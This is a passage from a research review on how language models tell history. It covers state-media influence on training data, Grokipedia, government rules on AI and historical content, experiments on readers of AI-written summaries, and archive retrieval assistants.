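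The usual ways of making stories more varied had little effect. Even when the models were shown all the earlier stories and told to write something as different as possible, their stories still resembled each other more than they resembled human stories. Simple changes to the prompt had worked better for metaphors about time. Raising the temperature made a clear difference only for a version of OLMo that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. This agrees with the evidence that preference training narrows what models write.

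Other studies of fiction report similar results. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) found that plot elements in a model's story often recur when models continue the same story again, while those in human stories rarely do. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that models writing Chinese fiction rigidly reproduce conventional templates.

No published study appears to have sorted models' accounts of real events into White's four plots. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) survey research that applies theories of narrative to language models and find that work on generating text has neglected non-fiction. Of the closest studies, *Multigenre AI-powered Story Composition* (2024) draws on White and Frye to build a tool for composing stories, and Jahrmann and colleagues cite White but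 compare names, wording and tone. The claim that models favour a particular plot for history is therefore still a hypothesis, supported by results on fiction, museum labels and speeches.

Models could help to test it by classifying large numbers of accounts. *Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models* (2026) had six models identify character roles in existing comedies, romances, tragedies and satires, and found consistent results across them. Romance and satire were harder than comedy and tragedy. In romances, the models recognised only 61.7 per cent of the characters who play the "donor", a helper of the hero. Models that miss such features might count too few romances, and agreement between models would not rule this out. *LLMs4All* cites research in which models agreed with each other about historical interpretation more than people did, and suggests that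 models could reduce subjective bias. However, models that learned from similar text may share a bias.

Historians would therefore need to classify at least a sample of the accounts without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. They would also need human accounts of the same events, at the same length, because if a model always tells the moon landing as a romance, most people may do the same. A simple first test could use the chronicle of Varn. Researchers could give its five entries to a hundred people, and to a model a hundred times, and ask for a short history each time. They could then count how often the histories leave out 1907 and 1919, and note which year each one ends on.

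## Studies of state and company influence on the record

Governments and companies can influence a model's account of the past by publishing so much text that it makes up a large part of the training corpus, by choosing how to train and instruct the model, or by making laws about what it may write. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces the effect of published text through six linked studies, five of them about China. The questions put to the models were about politics, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models tell history.

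### State media in the training data

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers articles they must print. Earlier research identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that party and commercial papers apparently published on such orders. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the whole collection "state-coordinated media".

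The first study searched for text from state articles in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from a huge public web archive. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages (1.64 per cent) matched. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword. The keywords included Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, so the finding covers some writing about the past.

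Most of the matching pages shared passages with a state article without reprinting it, and only 12 per cent came from a known government or news site. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the general information environment, in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

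In this study, state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common as text from Chinese Wikipedia when the researchers searched for both in the same way. The study's most quoted figure, 41 times, is unfair to Wikipedia because it compares pages anywhere on the web that share state phrasing with pages on Wikipedia's own site.

Commercial developers do not reveal their corpora, so in the second study the researchers looked for traces in the models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it wrote nearly the same ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, and completed the ordinary phrases no more often. The opening words of the state phrases had more varied continuations in CulturaX,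 so their endings were not easier to guess, and the models had probably seen them in training. But the rate does not measure how much state media the models have memorised, because the researchers picked phrases that a model was likely to have memorised.

### Whether the text changes the answers

Only the third study directly tests whether state media changes what a model writes. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched for topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary web pages with the state text removed. All the copies then had the same post-training, mostly in English.

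GPT-4o compared answers to 144 questions about China from copies of a model trained on extra Chinese text with answers from a copy without that training. After training on only 6,400 scripted news documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the copy without the extra training said that it is, while the copy trained on scripted news said that China is a democracy.

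The copies differed only in their training text, so that text caused the differences in their answers, at least in this model. Ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, though by less than the scripts did. Individual answers did not always follow this pattern. On whether local elections are fair, the answer from the copy trained on ordinary pages praised a multi-party system that China does not have, while the answer from the copy trained on unscripted state news mentioned that candidates need government approval.

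The effect may not be the same size in commercial models. The researchers trained Llama on the Chinese documents last, and the last text used in training tends to influence a model most. The effect was also smaller when they did the post-training in Chinese.

The extra training changed answers in Chinese most, so the researchers expected commercial models to be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, translated to hide which language it was asked in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other countries the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. When a language model did the judging, the figures for China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus.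 A fifth study found the same tendency with 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These audits show that the language of the question affects the answer, because nothing else about the question changed, but they do not show why. People who write in Chinese may describe China more warmly for reasons unrelated to the Publicity Department, and a model trained on their writing would learn to do the same.

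### Thirty-seven countries

In the last study, researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Finland. They asked four models about each country's institutions, leaders and political system, once in the national language and once in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

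The less free a country's press, the more its own language tended to produce answers favourable to that country. In the countries with the freest media, asking in the national language made little difference or led to slightly less favourable answers. Different measures of media freedom gave similar results. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so it is unlikely to arise because some languages produce more favourable text about everything.

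This is still a correlation between countries that differ in many other ways. A country with an unfree press may also have less text online, which would leave official websites with a larger share even without censorship. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone and argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. They make a good case that official text reaches commercial models and can shift a model's answers. No one yet knows how much of the difference between languages official text accounts for.

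### The rerun on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had essentially retired the models it studied by the time it appeared. The researchers so repeated their analyses on newer ones, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The *Cross-National Audit* tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and found the same relationship with press freedom.

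They changed the method slightly by leaving out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which the original study had kept. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 per cent of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent, so its result describes only the questions it answered in both languages.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models also completed more of the state phrases from memory. This is plausible, since larger models usually memorise more, but the old and new models were not tested in the same way. The researchers counted a match anywhere in the reply, and they let the new models write up to four times as much text. They also told only the new models to continue the phrase without commentary. These differences could account for some of the increase.

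### From political answers to history

Most of the questions called for a judgement of a political system, such as whether a country's courts are fair. The comparison of Chinese and English also covered some historical figures, including Mao, Stalin, Hitler, Bismarck and George Washington, and one question was whether each had done more good than harm. No question was about what happened in a famine, a war or a massacre.

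In the 37-country study, the questions about leaders concerned present-day politicians and showed much smaller differences than the questions about institutions. Waight and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of some models, especially Claude, to avoid judging political figures. Another possible reason is that the list included opposition politicians, whom state media are unlikely to praise.

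There is good reason to expect similar effects on history, because pretraining works the same way whatever the subject, and the Chinese Communist Party coordinates its account of the past as carefully as its account of the present. The party has adopted formal resolutions on its own history. Its 1981 resolution ranks Mao's achievements above his mistakes, and officials and textbooks have repeated that judgement ever since.

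However, survivors and historians outside mainland China have written extensively in Chinese about the famine of 1959 to 1961 and the Cultural Revolution, so a corpus may contain rival accounts in the same language. Favourability is also a poor measure of omission, because an answer can praise Mao's government and still give the famine's death toll, or criticise the government and leave the famine out.

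Official influence on historical answers is therefore likely, but the study did not measure it. A direct test would be to ask models about the famine in Chinese and in English, and count how often their answers mention the deaths and the policies that caused them.

### Why repetition favours organised publishers

Coordinated publishers have an advantage even over an equal number of independent witnesses. Suppose 100 pages about the shooting at Varn repeat the police's sentence, "Order was restored at the dam", and another 100 carry the memories of strikers and their families, each in different words. If a model learned only exact wording, it would give the police's sentence a probability of 50 per cent and each witness's sentence 0.5 per cent. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would then produce the police's sentence in 99 per cent of answers, although it appeared on only half of the pages.

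Real models do better than this because they learn that differently worded sentences can mean the same thing, so the witnesses' accounts would support each other to some extent. But they would also disagree about details, start at different points and use different names for the same policeman, which makes a shared account harder to learn than a fixed sentence.

Deduplication is likely to remove only some of the official copies. CulturaX still contained 3.1 million pages with state phrasing after it was deduplicated. Software that detects near-identical pages will usually keep a page that quotes an official paragraph among other material.

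State-owned outlets often put their articles online for free, while independent newspapers increasingly use paywalls or sue AI companies to keep their work out of training data. Censorship also removes accounts that might have competed with the state's. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere.

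All of this can happen without anyone targeting language models. The researchers have no evidence that governments targeted them in the past, but they expect some to try now that the method is known.

### The same effect in democracies

One objection is that democracies also repeat national stories, in textbooks, films and anniversary speeches. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* argues that the criteria in the *Nature* paper fit American accounts of the country's founding just as well.

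The 37-country study is evidence against the idea that every country's text flatters its government equally. If that were true, Finnish and Norwegian should have the same effect as Turkmen. The researchers also found no clear sign that English answers were more favourable than Chinese ones to American and British institutions.

But these results do not settle the matter. The main analysis used English as the standard of comparison, so any bias that English text introduces was built into that standard. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese mostly gave the same results, but the study did not treat English as the national language of any of its 37 countries. More importantly, a free press can attack a government every day and still repeat the usual story of how the nation began, which questions about courts and elections would not reveal.

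The paper's supplement gives some support to the objection. The researchers asked three models, in the languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive various vaccines. The models gave the American age in 64.8 to 77.8 per cent of answers. Some of this is coincidence, since many countries recommend the same ages. But where a country's advice differed, the models still gave the American age 50.8 to 68.8 per cent of the time, so American advice displaced other countries' advice without the United States needing to censor anyone.

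The language of a question also affects a model's account of history even where the press is not strictly controlled. In the disputed-inventions study, models named the Brazilian aviator Santos-Dumont more often in Portuguese, although Brazil's newspapers are much freer than China's. The objection is therefore right that frequency favours whoever publishes most, under any form of government. But censorship can also keep the rival account out of the corpus entirely. By contrast, a model has plenty of text to draw on when an American user asks about the people George Washington enslaved.

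### Grok and Grokipedia

Developers can also change the record on purpose. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, posted on X that a new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". He said xAI would then retrain Grok on the result, because models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage.

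Correcting errors is a reasonable aim, but the plan went further than the filtering that every developer does, because Grok would identify the errors and then be trained on its own corrections. A model trained on an ordinary corpus may still produce a rare account when a user asks for it by name, but if Grok had deleted that account as false, the next model's training data would contain neither the account nor the evidence that anyone had disputed the matter. xAI has not published Grok's training corpus, so outsiders cannot tell how far the company carried out the plan.

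xAI released Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia, to the public on 27 October 2025. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. Grok writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations, while readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit (*Epistemic Substitution*, 2025).

At first, Grokipedia changed less than Musk's announcement implied. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 per cent of the articles carried Wikipedia's licence and were on average 90 per cent similar to the originals, while the others were 77 per cent similar. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and cited twice as many sources, with more academic and government sources but also a larger share of unreliable ones. The citations included 42 to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, which English Wikipedia does not cite. These are a tiny fraction of all citations, but they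 matter a great deal for any article on the Holocaust that relies on one of them.

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) comes closest to measuring emplotment. It compares articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories by mapping the people and groups in them and the relations between them. The maps were largely the same for both encyclopaedias, but Grokipedia's evaluative language was more moralising and put more stress on conflict, which would give readers stronger hints about whom to blame. The evidence on tone is mixed, though. Earlier work reviewed in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that some political articles were more flattering on Grokipedia and put less emphasis on controversy.

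Grokipedia does not simply favour one party. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians, from Andrew Jackson to members of the present Congress. Nine in ten of Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans read as if a more conservative author had written them, compared with only about half of its biographies of Democrats.

Posztos attributes the asymmetry to the politicians' own views. Among the 1,022 with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had biographies that seemed to be written by more conservative authors, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Biographies of the most liberal politicians were further to the left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and those of the most conservative were further to the right. Biographies of Republicans whose races had received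 money from Musk's political action committee showed no extra bias. Grok's text may therefore reflect each subject's point of view more than Wikipedia's does, although the comparison cannot show whether xAI intended this.

An encyclopaedia written by a model could also help with neglected history. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found many errors but also found that Grokipedia was good at turning up details from obscure corners of the internet. Those details are useful only if somebody corrects the mistakes around them, and corrections depend on one company. Masnick and Moody's Techdirt coverage includes an August 2026 report, based on a Lawfare investigation, that Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April. Users who had pointed out that SpaceX had gone public in June were still waiting for a review.

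### Government rules on how models present history

Seven Chinese government bodies issued interim rules on generative AI in July 2023. Services for the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the country's image. The rules restrict accounts of history through these general bans and through other laws, such as a 2018 law against distorting or denying the deeds of the country's heroes and martyrs, rather than through a list of forbidden subjects.

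Technical requirements from February 2024 are more specific. Developers must test a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They must also test it on at least 500 questions it should answer, including questions about Chinese history and about heroes and martyrs, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. Developers therefore need a model that gives an acceptable account of the past rather than one that refuses to discuss it.

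The government's stated aims are to promote the healthy development of AI and to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Chinese leaders also argue that "historical nihilism", their term for accounts that undermine the Party's version of history, helped to bring down the Soviet Union.

In January 2025, journalists found that DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Like the refusals to analyse Nazi documents, this refusal at least shows users that something is missing.

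The American rules affect what the government buys. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its first example was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. This evidently referred to Google's Gemini, which had stopped generating images of people in February 2024 after users published such pictures. In the order, Trump blamed training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Both explanations attribute the false pictures to the developer's choices rather than the training corpus.

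The order requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful, which includes prioritising historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they should not favour. Trump justified the order by saying that Americans need reliable answers from AI, and that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy biased ones.

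The problem with the order is who decides that an account is accurate, especially when its example of an unacceptable ideology comes from one side only. Few historians would object to accuracy itself or to admitting uncertainty. The order has a much narrower legal reach than the Chinese rules, since a company can ignore it by giving up federal contracts. But a developer that sells similar models to everyone may find it easier to change them all.

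### Separating frequency, design and law

A model's answer may favour a government because of the balance of its training data, a developer's decision or a legal requirement, and researchers can seldom tell which from the answer alone. Comparing answers across languages and companies can narrow down the cause. If many companies' models become more favourable when the language changes, the likely cause is the text available in that language. If models from different companies disagree in the same language, their developers' choices are a better explanation, though the law may have required some of those choices.

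DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows why models need to be compared both across languages and with each other. Its Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one only 59 per cent of the time. *Model Audit* explains that this gap was small because the English answers were already strongly favourable, so it is not a sign of balance. When the *Cross-Model Audit* compared models within the same language, V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

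Chinese state media may have contributed to this, but American models that have memorised some of the same phrases write less warmly about China in English. DeepSeek's selection of training data or its post-training must account for much of the difference. Only the company's records could show whether its staff made those choices to comply with the law, to please Chinese customers or for some other reason.

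## Experiments and surveys on people who read AI-written history

Slanted answers from a model can change what the public believes about the past only if people ask models about history. Fuqua and Townsend's *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* reports a January 2026 survey of 1,144 US adults, in which 46 per cent had used an AI tool to learn about the history of a subject and 19 per cent did so at least weekly. This was the most common of the twelve tasks the survey listed. Men were more likely than women to do it at least weekly (23 per cent compared with 15), and almost 60 per cent of people aged 60 or over had never done it.

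"The history of a subject" could mean the origins of a war or of a football club, so the survey can't show how many people ask about revolutions or massacres. It may also miss people who read AI summaries above their search results without thinking of them as AI.

A narrower question produced lower figures. In 2025 Mykola Makhortykh and Victoria Vziatysheva surveyed 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany, and found that 18.6 per cent of the Americans and 12.7 per cent of the Germans had used chatbots for information about the Holocaust. Makhortykh worries in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that chatbots will draw people away from museums and memorials. Search engines at least sometimes direct people to these institutions' websites, but chatbots answer directly, so their users have little reason to open any links.

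Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 Gallup poll, 7 per cent of US adults relied on AI substantially for news and 57 per cent never used it for news. Up to 43 per cent therefore used it for news at least a little, which is close to the figure for history, so the 7 per cent figure does not show that people are more willing to ask AI about the past than the present.

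### Students and museum visitors

Teenagers use AI more than adults do. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, and 70 per cent used AI for schoolwork. A quarter of those users sometimes handed in an AI answer unchanged. Only 26 per cent of all the teenagers had ever had a teacher discuss how to judge whether information from AI is accurate. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Pew survey from autumn 2025, in which 54 per cent used AI for schoolwork and 57 per cent used it to search for information. The two surveys used different questions, so some of the increase from 54 to 70 per cent may not be real growth. Neither gives a separate figure for history lessons.

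Adults who consult AI about history often don't want museums to use it. The American Alliance of Museums' *AI in Museums and Community Trust* (2026) describes a survey of 2,045 US adults in January 2026. Only 9 per cent were happy for museum staff to use AI whenever they wanted, including in exhibitions. The other 91 per cent chose answers that ruled out AI-written exhibition text. If both January surveys represent the same population, at least 37 per cent of adults have used AI to learn some history but would not accept it in exhibition text. These views can be consistent, because people may expect a museum to be more reliable than a quick answer at home.

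### A strike and a student protest

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether AI-written history affects readers' opinions. Their 1,912 participants resembled the US population in age, education, politics and several other respects. Each participant read about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

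The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. The first came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers only told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it political survey questions with liberal or conservative answers, as if the answers were its own. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

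After each text, participants answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school and university courses should promote social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
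|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. With about 478 readers per version, each difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 points either way, so the effect of the default version could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. An average difference of 0.10 would result if one reader in ten moved by a full point and the rest did not move. Shu and colleagues describe this difference as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is, because the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5.

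The liberal version made the opinions of liberal, moderate and conservative readers more liberal, by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version significantly affected only conservatives, moving their opinions 0.17 points further to the right. The default version had no significant effect in any of the three groups when each was analysed separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within the groups. The evidence that ordinary, unslanted requests influence readers is therefore much weaker than the evidence that deliberately slanted ones do.

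The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it shows that the default summaries and Wikipedia left readers with different opinions, but not which of them changed readers' opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) did include such a comparison, for public debates outside history. It showed 2,004 people mock search pages with or without an AI summary, and those who saw a summary reported attitudes closer to its position than those who saw none.

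The main result also depends on only four texts, two default summaries and two edited Wikipedia articles, because each version consisted of one text per event. Having many readers doesn't make up for this. Shu and colleagues partly addressed the problem by having GPT-4o summarise a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. GPT-4o tended to frame these liberally too, even without the instruction to act as a historian. But they did not test whether those summaries changed anyone's opinions.

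Newer tools can reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) checked 41,331 summaries of news articles written by three AI browsers and found them much less ideologically biased than the originals. However, the browsers worked from existing articles, whereas GPT-4o chose what to include in its account of the strike. The summaries also expressed less anger and fear, which may be an improvement for ordinary political news but could sanitise an account of a massacre.

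### How an accurate summary can change an opinion

An accurate summary can still influence a reader through what it includes and omits. Suppose someone who has never heard of Varn reads the romance, which leaves out the shooting of 1907. When asked whether police should break up strikes on public works, this reader knows that the dam saved lives but doesn't know that three labourers died. Someone who reads the tragedy learns about the deaths but not that the dam ever worked. Both reason from true statements, but they may reach opposite conclusions because each takes a partial account as a fair sample of what happened.

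Emphasis can affect readers even when the facts are the same. "Although police shot dead three strikers, the dam later held back a record flood" makes the deaths secondary to the dam's success. "Although the dam later held back a record flood, police shot dead three strikers to get it built" makes them the main point, and "to get it built" adds a motive that isn't in the chronicle. The experiment did not vary selection and emphasis separately, so it can't show which one influenced readers. To separate them, researchers could give every group the same facts and change only their order and wording.

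Readers can discount a slant they recognise, as many do with a party newspaper, but they may find this harder with AI summaries. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews on 278 people. Participants said they preferred reviews by other users, but often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them. The result may not carry over to history, because people may have less reason to be on guard when choosing a product than when reading about an event such as a strike.

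### Better recall of the same facts

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), by the same research group, reports two experiments in which people who read AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly than people who read human-written texts.

In the first study, 193 participants read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. The test favoured the AI summary because ChatGPT had written the five questions from the blog post, and the researchers then gave it the questions and answers and told it to write a summary that included the information needed to answer them.

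The second experiment was fairer. It compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia articles that the researchers had edited to a similar length, and used three questions per event that readers could answer from any version. GPT-4o still helped to write the questions, although the researchers checked them against all the texts. The paper reports 1,912 participants here too, with the same events, the same four versions and the same ethics approval number as the opinion study. The two papers therefore almost certainly describe one experiment that measured both recall and opinions. (The exclusions listed in *Generating the Past* actually leave 1,893 people, and its introduction gives 1,907, but the results were similar with all 2,008 who completed the study.)

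In both experiments, readers of the AI summary scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than readers of the human text. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen reader from the AI group would outscore one from the human-text group about 63 per cent of the time. The advantage appeared across levels of income, education and digital literacy. It was not significant among the 115 Black participants, but the estimate was positive and the group was small. Telling readers that AI had written the text did not significantly change the advantage.

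Karell and colleagues suspect that the AI summaries were simply easier to read, since their sentences tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's. Cutting a long Wikipedia article to a few paragraphs may also have made it less coherent.

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Melumad and Yun, reports contrasting results for a different kind of learning. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people who learned from a model's synthesis risked developing shallower knowledge than people who used an ordinary web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to readers of a summary not having to find and combine sources themselves.

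The two findings are compatible because Karell and colleagues gave everyone a single finished text and tested recall immediately afterwards, while people who search the web have to compare several texts. An AI summary might therefore be a better introduction than an encyclopaedia article but a poor substitute for reading several sources at length.

### What better recall is worth

The recall test could not detect a skewed selection, because it covered only facts that every version contained. Suppose one group reads all five entries about Varn, and each reader has a 60 per cent chance of remembering each entry. Another group reads a clearer summary that omits the shooting, and each reader has an 80 per cent chance of remembering each of the other four entries. On a test of the four shared entries, the second group averages 80 per cent and the first 60. The second group also remembers slightly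 more in total, an average of 3.2 entries compared with 3.0. But none of its members knows about the shooting, compared with 60 per cent of the first group.

The clearer summary benefits people who would otherwise have read nothing, because they remember four facts well. But it may leave those who would have read a fuller account worse off if the omitted fifth fact changes the meaning of the other four.

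In the second experiment, readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also had better recall than readers of Wikipedia, and those who read the conservative version tended to do slightly better than readers of the other AI versions. A slanted account can therefore be as memorable as a default one. Readers can also remember an account without accepting its point of view, since the conservative version had no detectable effect on the opinions of liberals or moderates. Good recall is evidence that a text is clear, but it is little evidence of whether the text is fair or persuasive.

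### What nobody has measured

Neither experiment measured what kind of story readers thought they had read. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, came closer by studying the common belief that people used to be more moral than they are now. Surveys over many years give little support to this story of decline. The researchers had 240 people talk either to talkie, whose training text stops around 1930, or to GPT-5.5, and then predict how the model would judge morally contested situations. Afterwards, the talkie group was less inclined than the GPT-5.5 group to see the past as more moral than the present.

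The experiment shows that contact with a model can change a person's general picture of the past, in this case apparently for the better. It can't show that the age of the training text caused the change, because talkie is also much smaller than GPT-5.5 and differs from it in other ways.

Repeated exposure may matter more than any single answer. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher on the opinion study, says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the study's effects are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some evidence for this outside history, as people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. However, a tenth summary with a familiar slant might add little to the first nine, and people also hear about history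 from teachers, films and relatives. A study would have to follow the same readers for months to test whether the effects compound.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current assistants often search the web before they answer, which could change what they select and how they frame it. The opinion and recall experiments also gave people a fixed text, with no chance to ask follow-up questions. The events, the readers and the conservative-to-liberal scale were all American. A German asking about the Holocaust or a Korean asking about colonial rule would have different prior knowledge and come from a country with different political divisions, so it is hard to tell from the results how such readers would respond.

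Researchers also don't know how often readers notice an omission. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, explain that omissions are hard to check even with software, because missing information leaves no passage to inspect. Their method needs the source text and a fact to look for, and most people who ask a chatbot about a strike have neither. Researchers could give people accounts with and without a crucial event, then record how complete each account seemed to them and what they asked next. Asking readers whether the account had swayed them would be less informative, because Wang and colleagues' participants often misjudged this.

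## Trials of ways to recover omitted history

If readers cannot notice an omission, they cannot ask about it, so the missing history has to be recovered another way. Developers and researchers have tried connecting models to archives, changing how software picks a model's words, training models only on old text, and having models guess at undocumented events. Most of the trials measured accuracy, relevance or period style, and few directly measured how much omitted history a method recovered.

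### Assistants that search an archive

Retrieval lets a model answer from records that were never in its training corpus. In October 2024, the European Parliament launched Ask the EP Archives, a retrieval assistant that uses Anthropic's Claude. Euronews (2024) reported that it would make over two million official documents, some from as early as 1952, available in several European languages instead of only French. According to Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*, the assistant cut the time people spend finding and analysing documents by 80 per cent.

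Luxembourg's national library has a chatbot for its digitised newspapers. The library explains on eluxemburgensia.lu that software searches eight million articles, picks a fixed number by subject and passes them to ChatGPT, which writes the answer. The library says this is less exhaustive than a keyword search. For example, the chatbot cannot list every opening date of the yearly Schueberfouer funfair unless a single article contains them all. Historians at C2DH, a research centre at the University of Luxembourg, tested the chatbot in a workshop. Broad questions often produced very general answers that mixed several periods, while specific questions brought up relevant material.

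The US National Archives planned to open a pilot called ArchieAI to the public in December 2024. 404 Media's *‘AI-Mazing Tech-Venture’* reported that employees had concerns about it. The archive's inventory of AI projects lists the tool as a way to search the catalogue by meaning instead of by keyword.

Critics object mainly to how institutions present these tools. The European Parliament tells website visitors that they can "chat directly with the Archive's documents". Scholars who have examined the assistants argue that such wording presents the digitised part of an archive as the whole. People decided which records to keep and which to scan, and the software then selects a few of the scans for each answer. The Parliament's repository held over 2.3 million digital documents in 2024, according to Delepine (2025). By one early account, though, the assistant drew each answer from at most ten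 of 75,000 files that staff had checked for quality. In the American case, 96 per cent of pages are not online, so even a perfect search would miss them.

The same scholars accept that the assistants are useful for finding documents that share a theme but no keyword. They suggest stating prominently how many documents each response is based on, and calling the response a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. Their evidence that people are misled is limited to examples, such as an online comment welcoming the Parliament's tool as unfiltered history. Many people misunderstood archives before chatbots existed, so showing that the assistants make this worse would require a survey of users.

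There is little public evidence on accuracy either. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, obtained documents showing that the Parliament had tested its system on 30 questions in French. ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) highlights an answer that named a first president as "Robert Schuman 7", possibly the address of a Brussels café. The complaint confuses the presidents of the Commission and the Parliament. Schuman did preside over the Parliament's forerunner from 1958, so the stray number may be the only mistake. More seriously, the documents describe a tool for researchers and archivists, and the Parliament had not assessed it for use by the general public.

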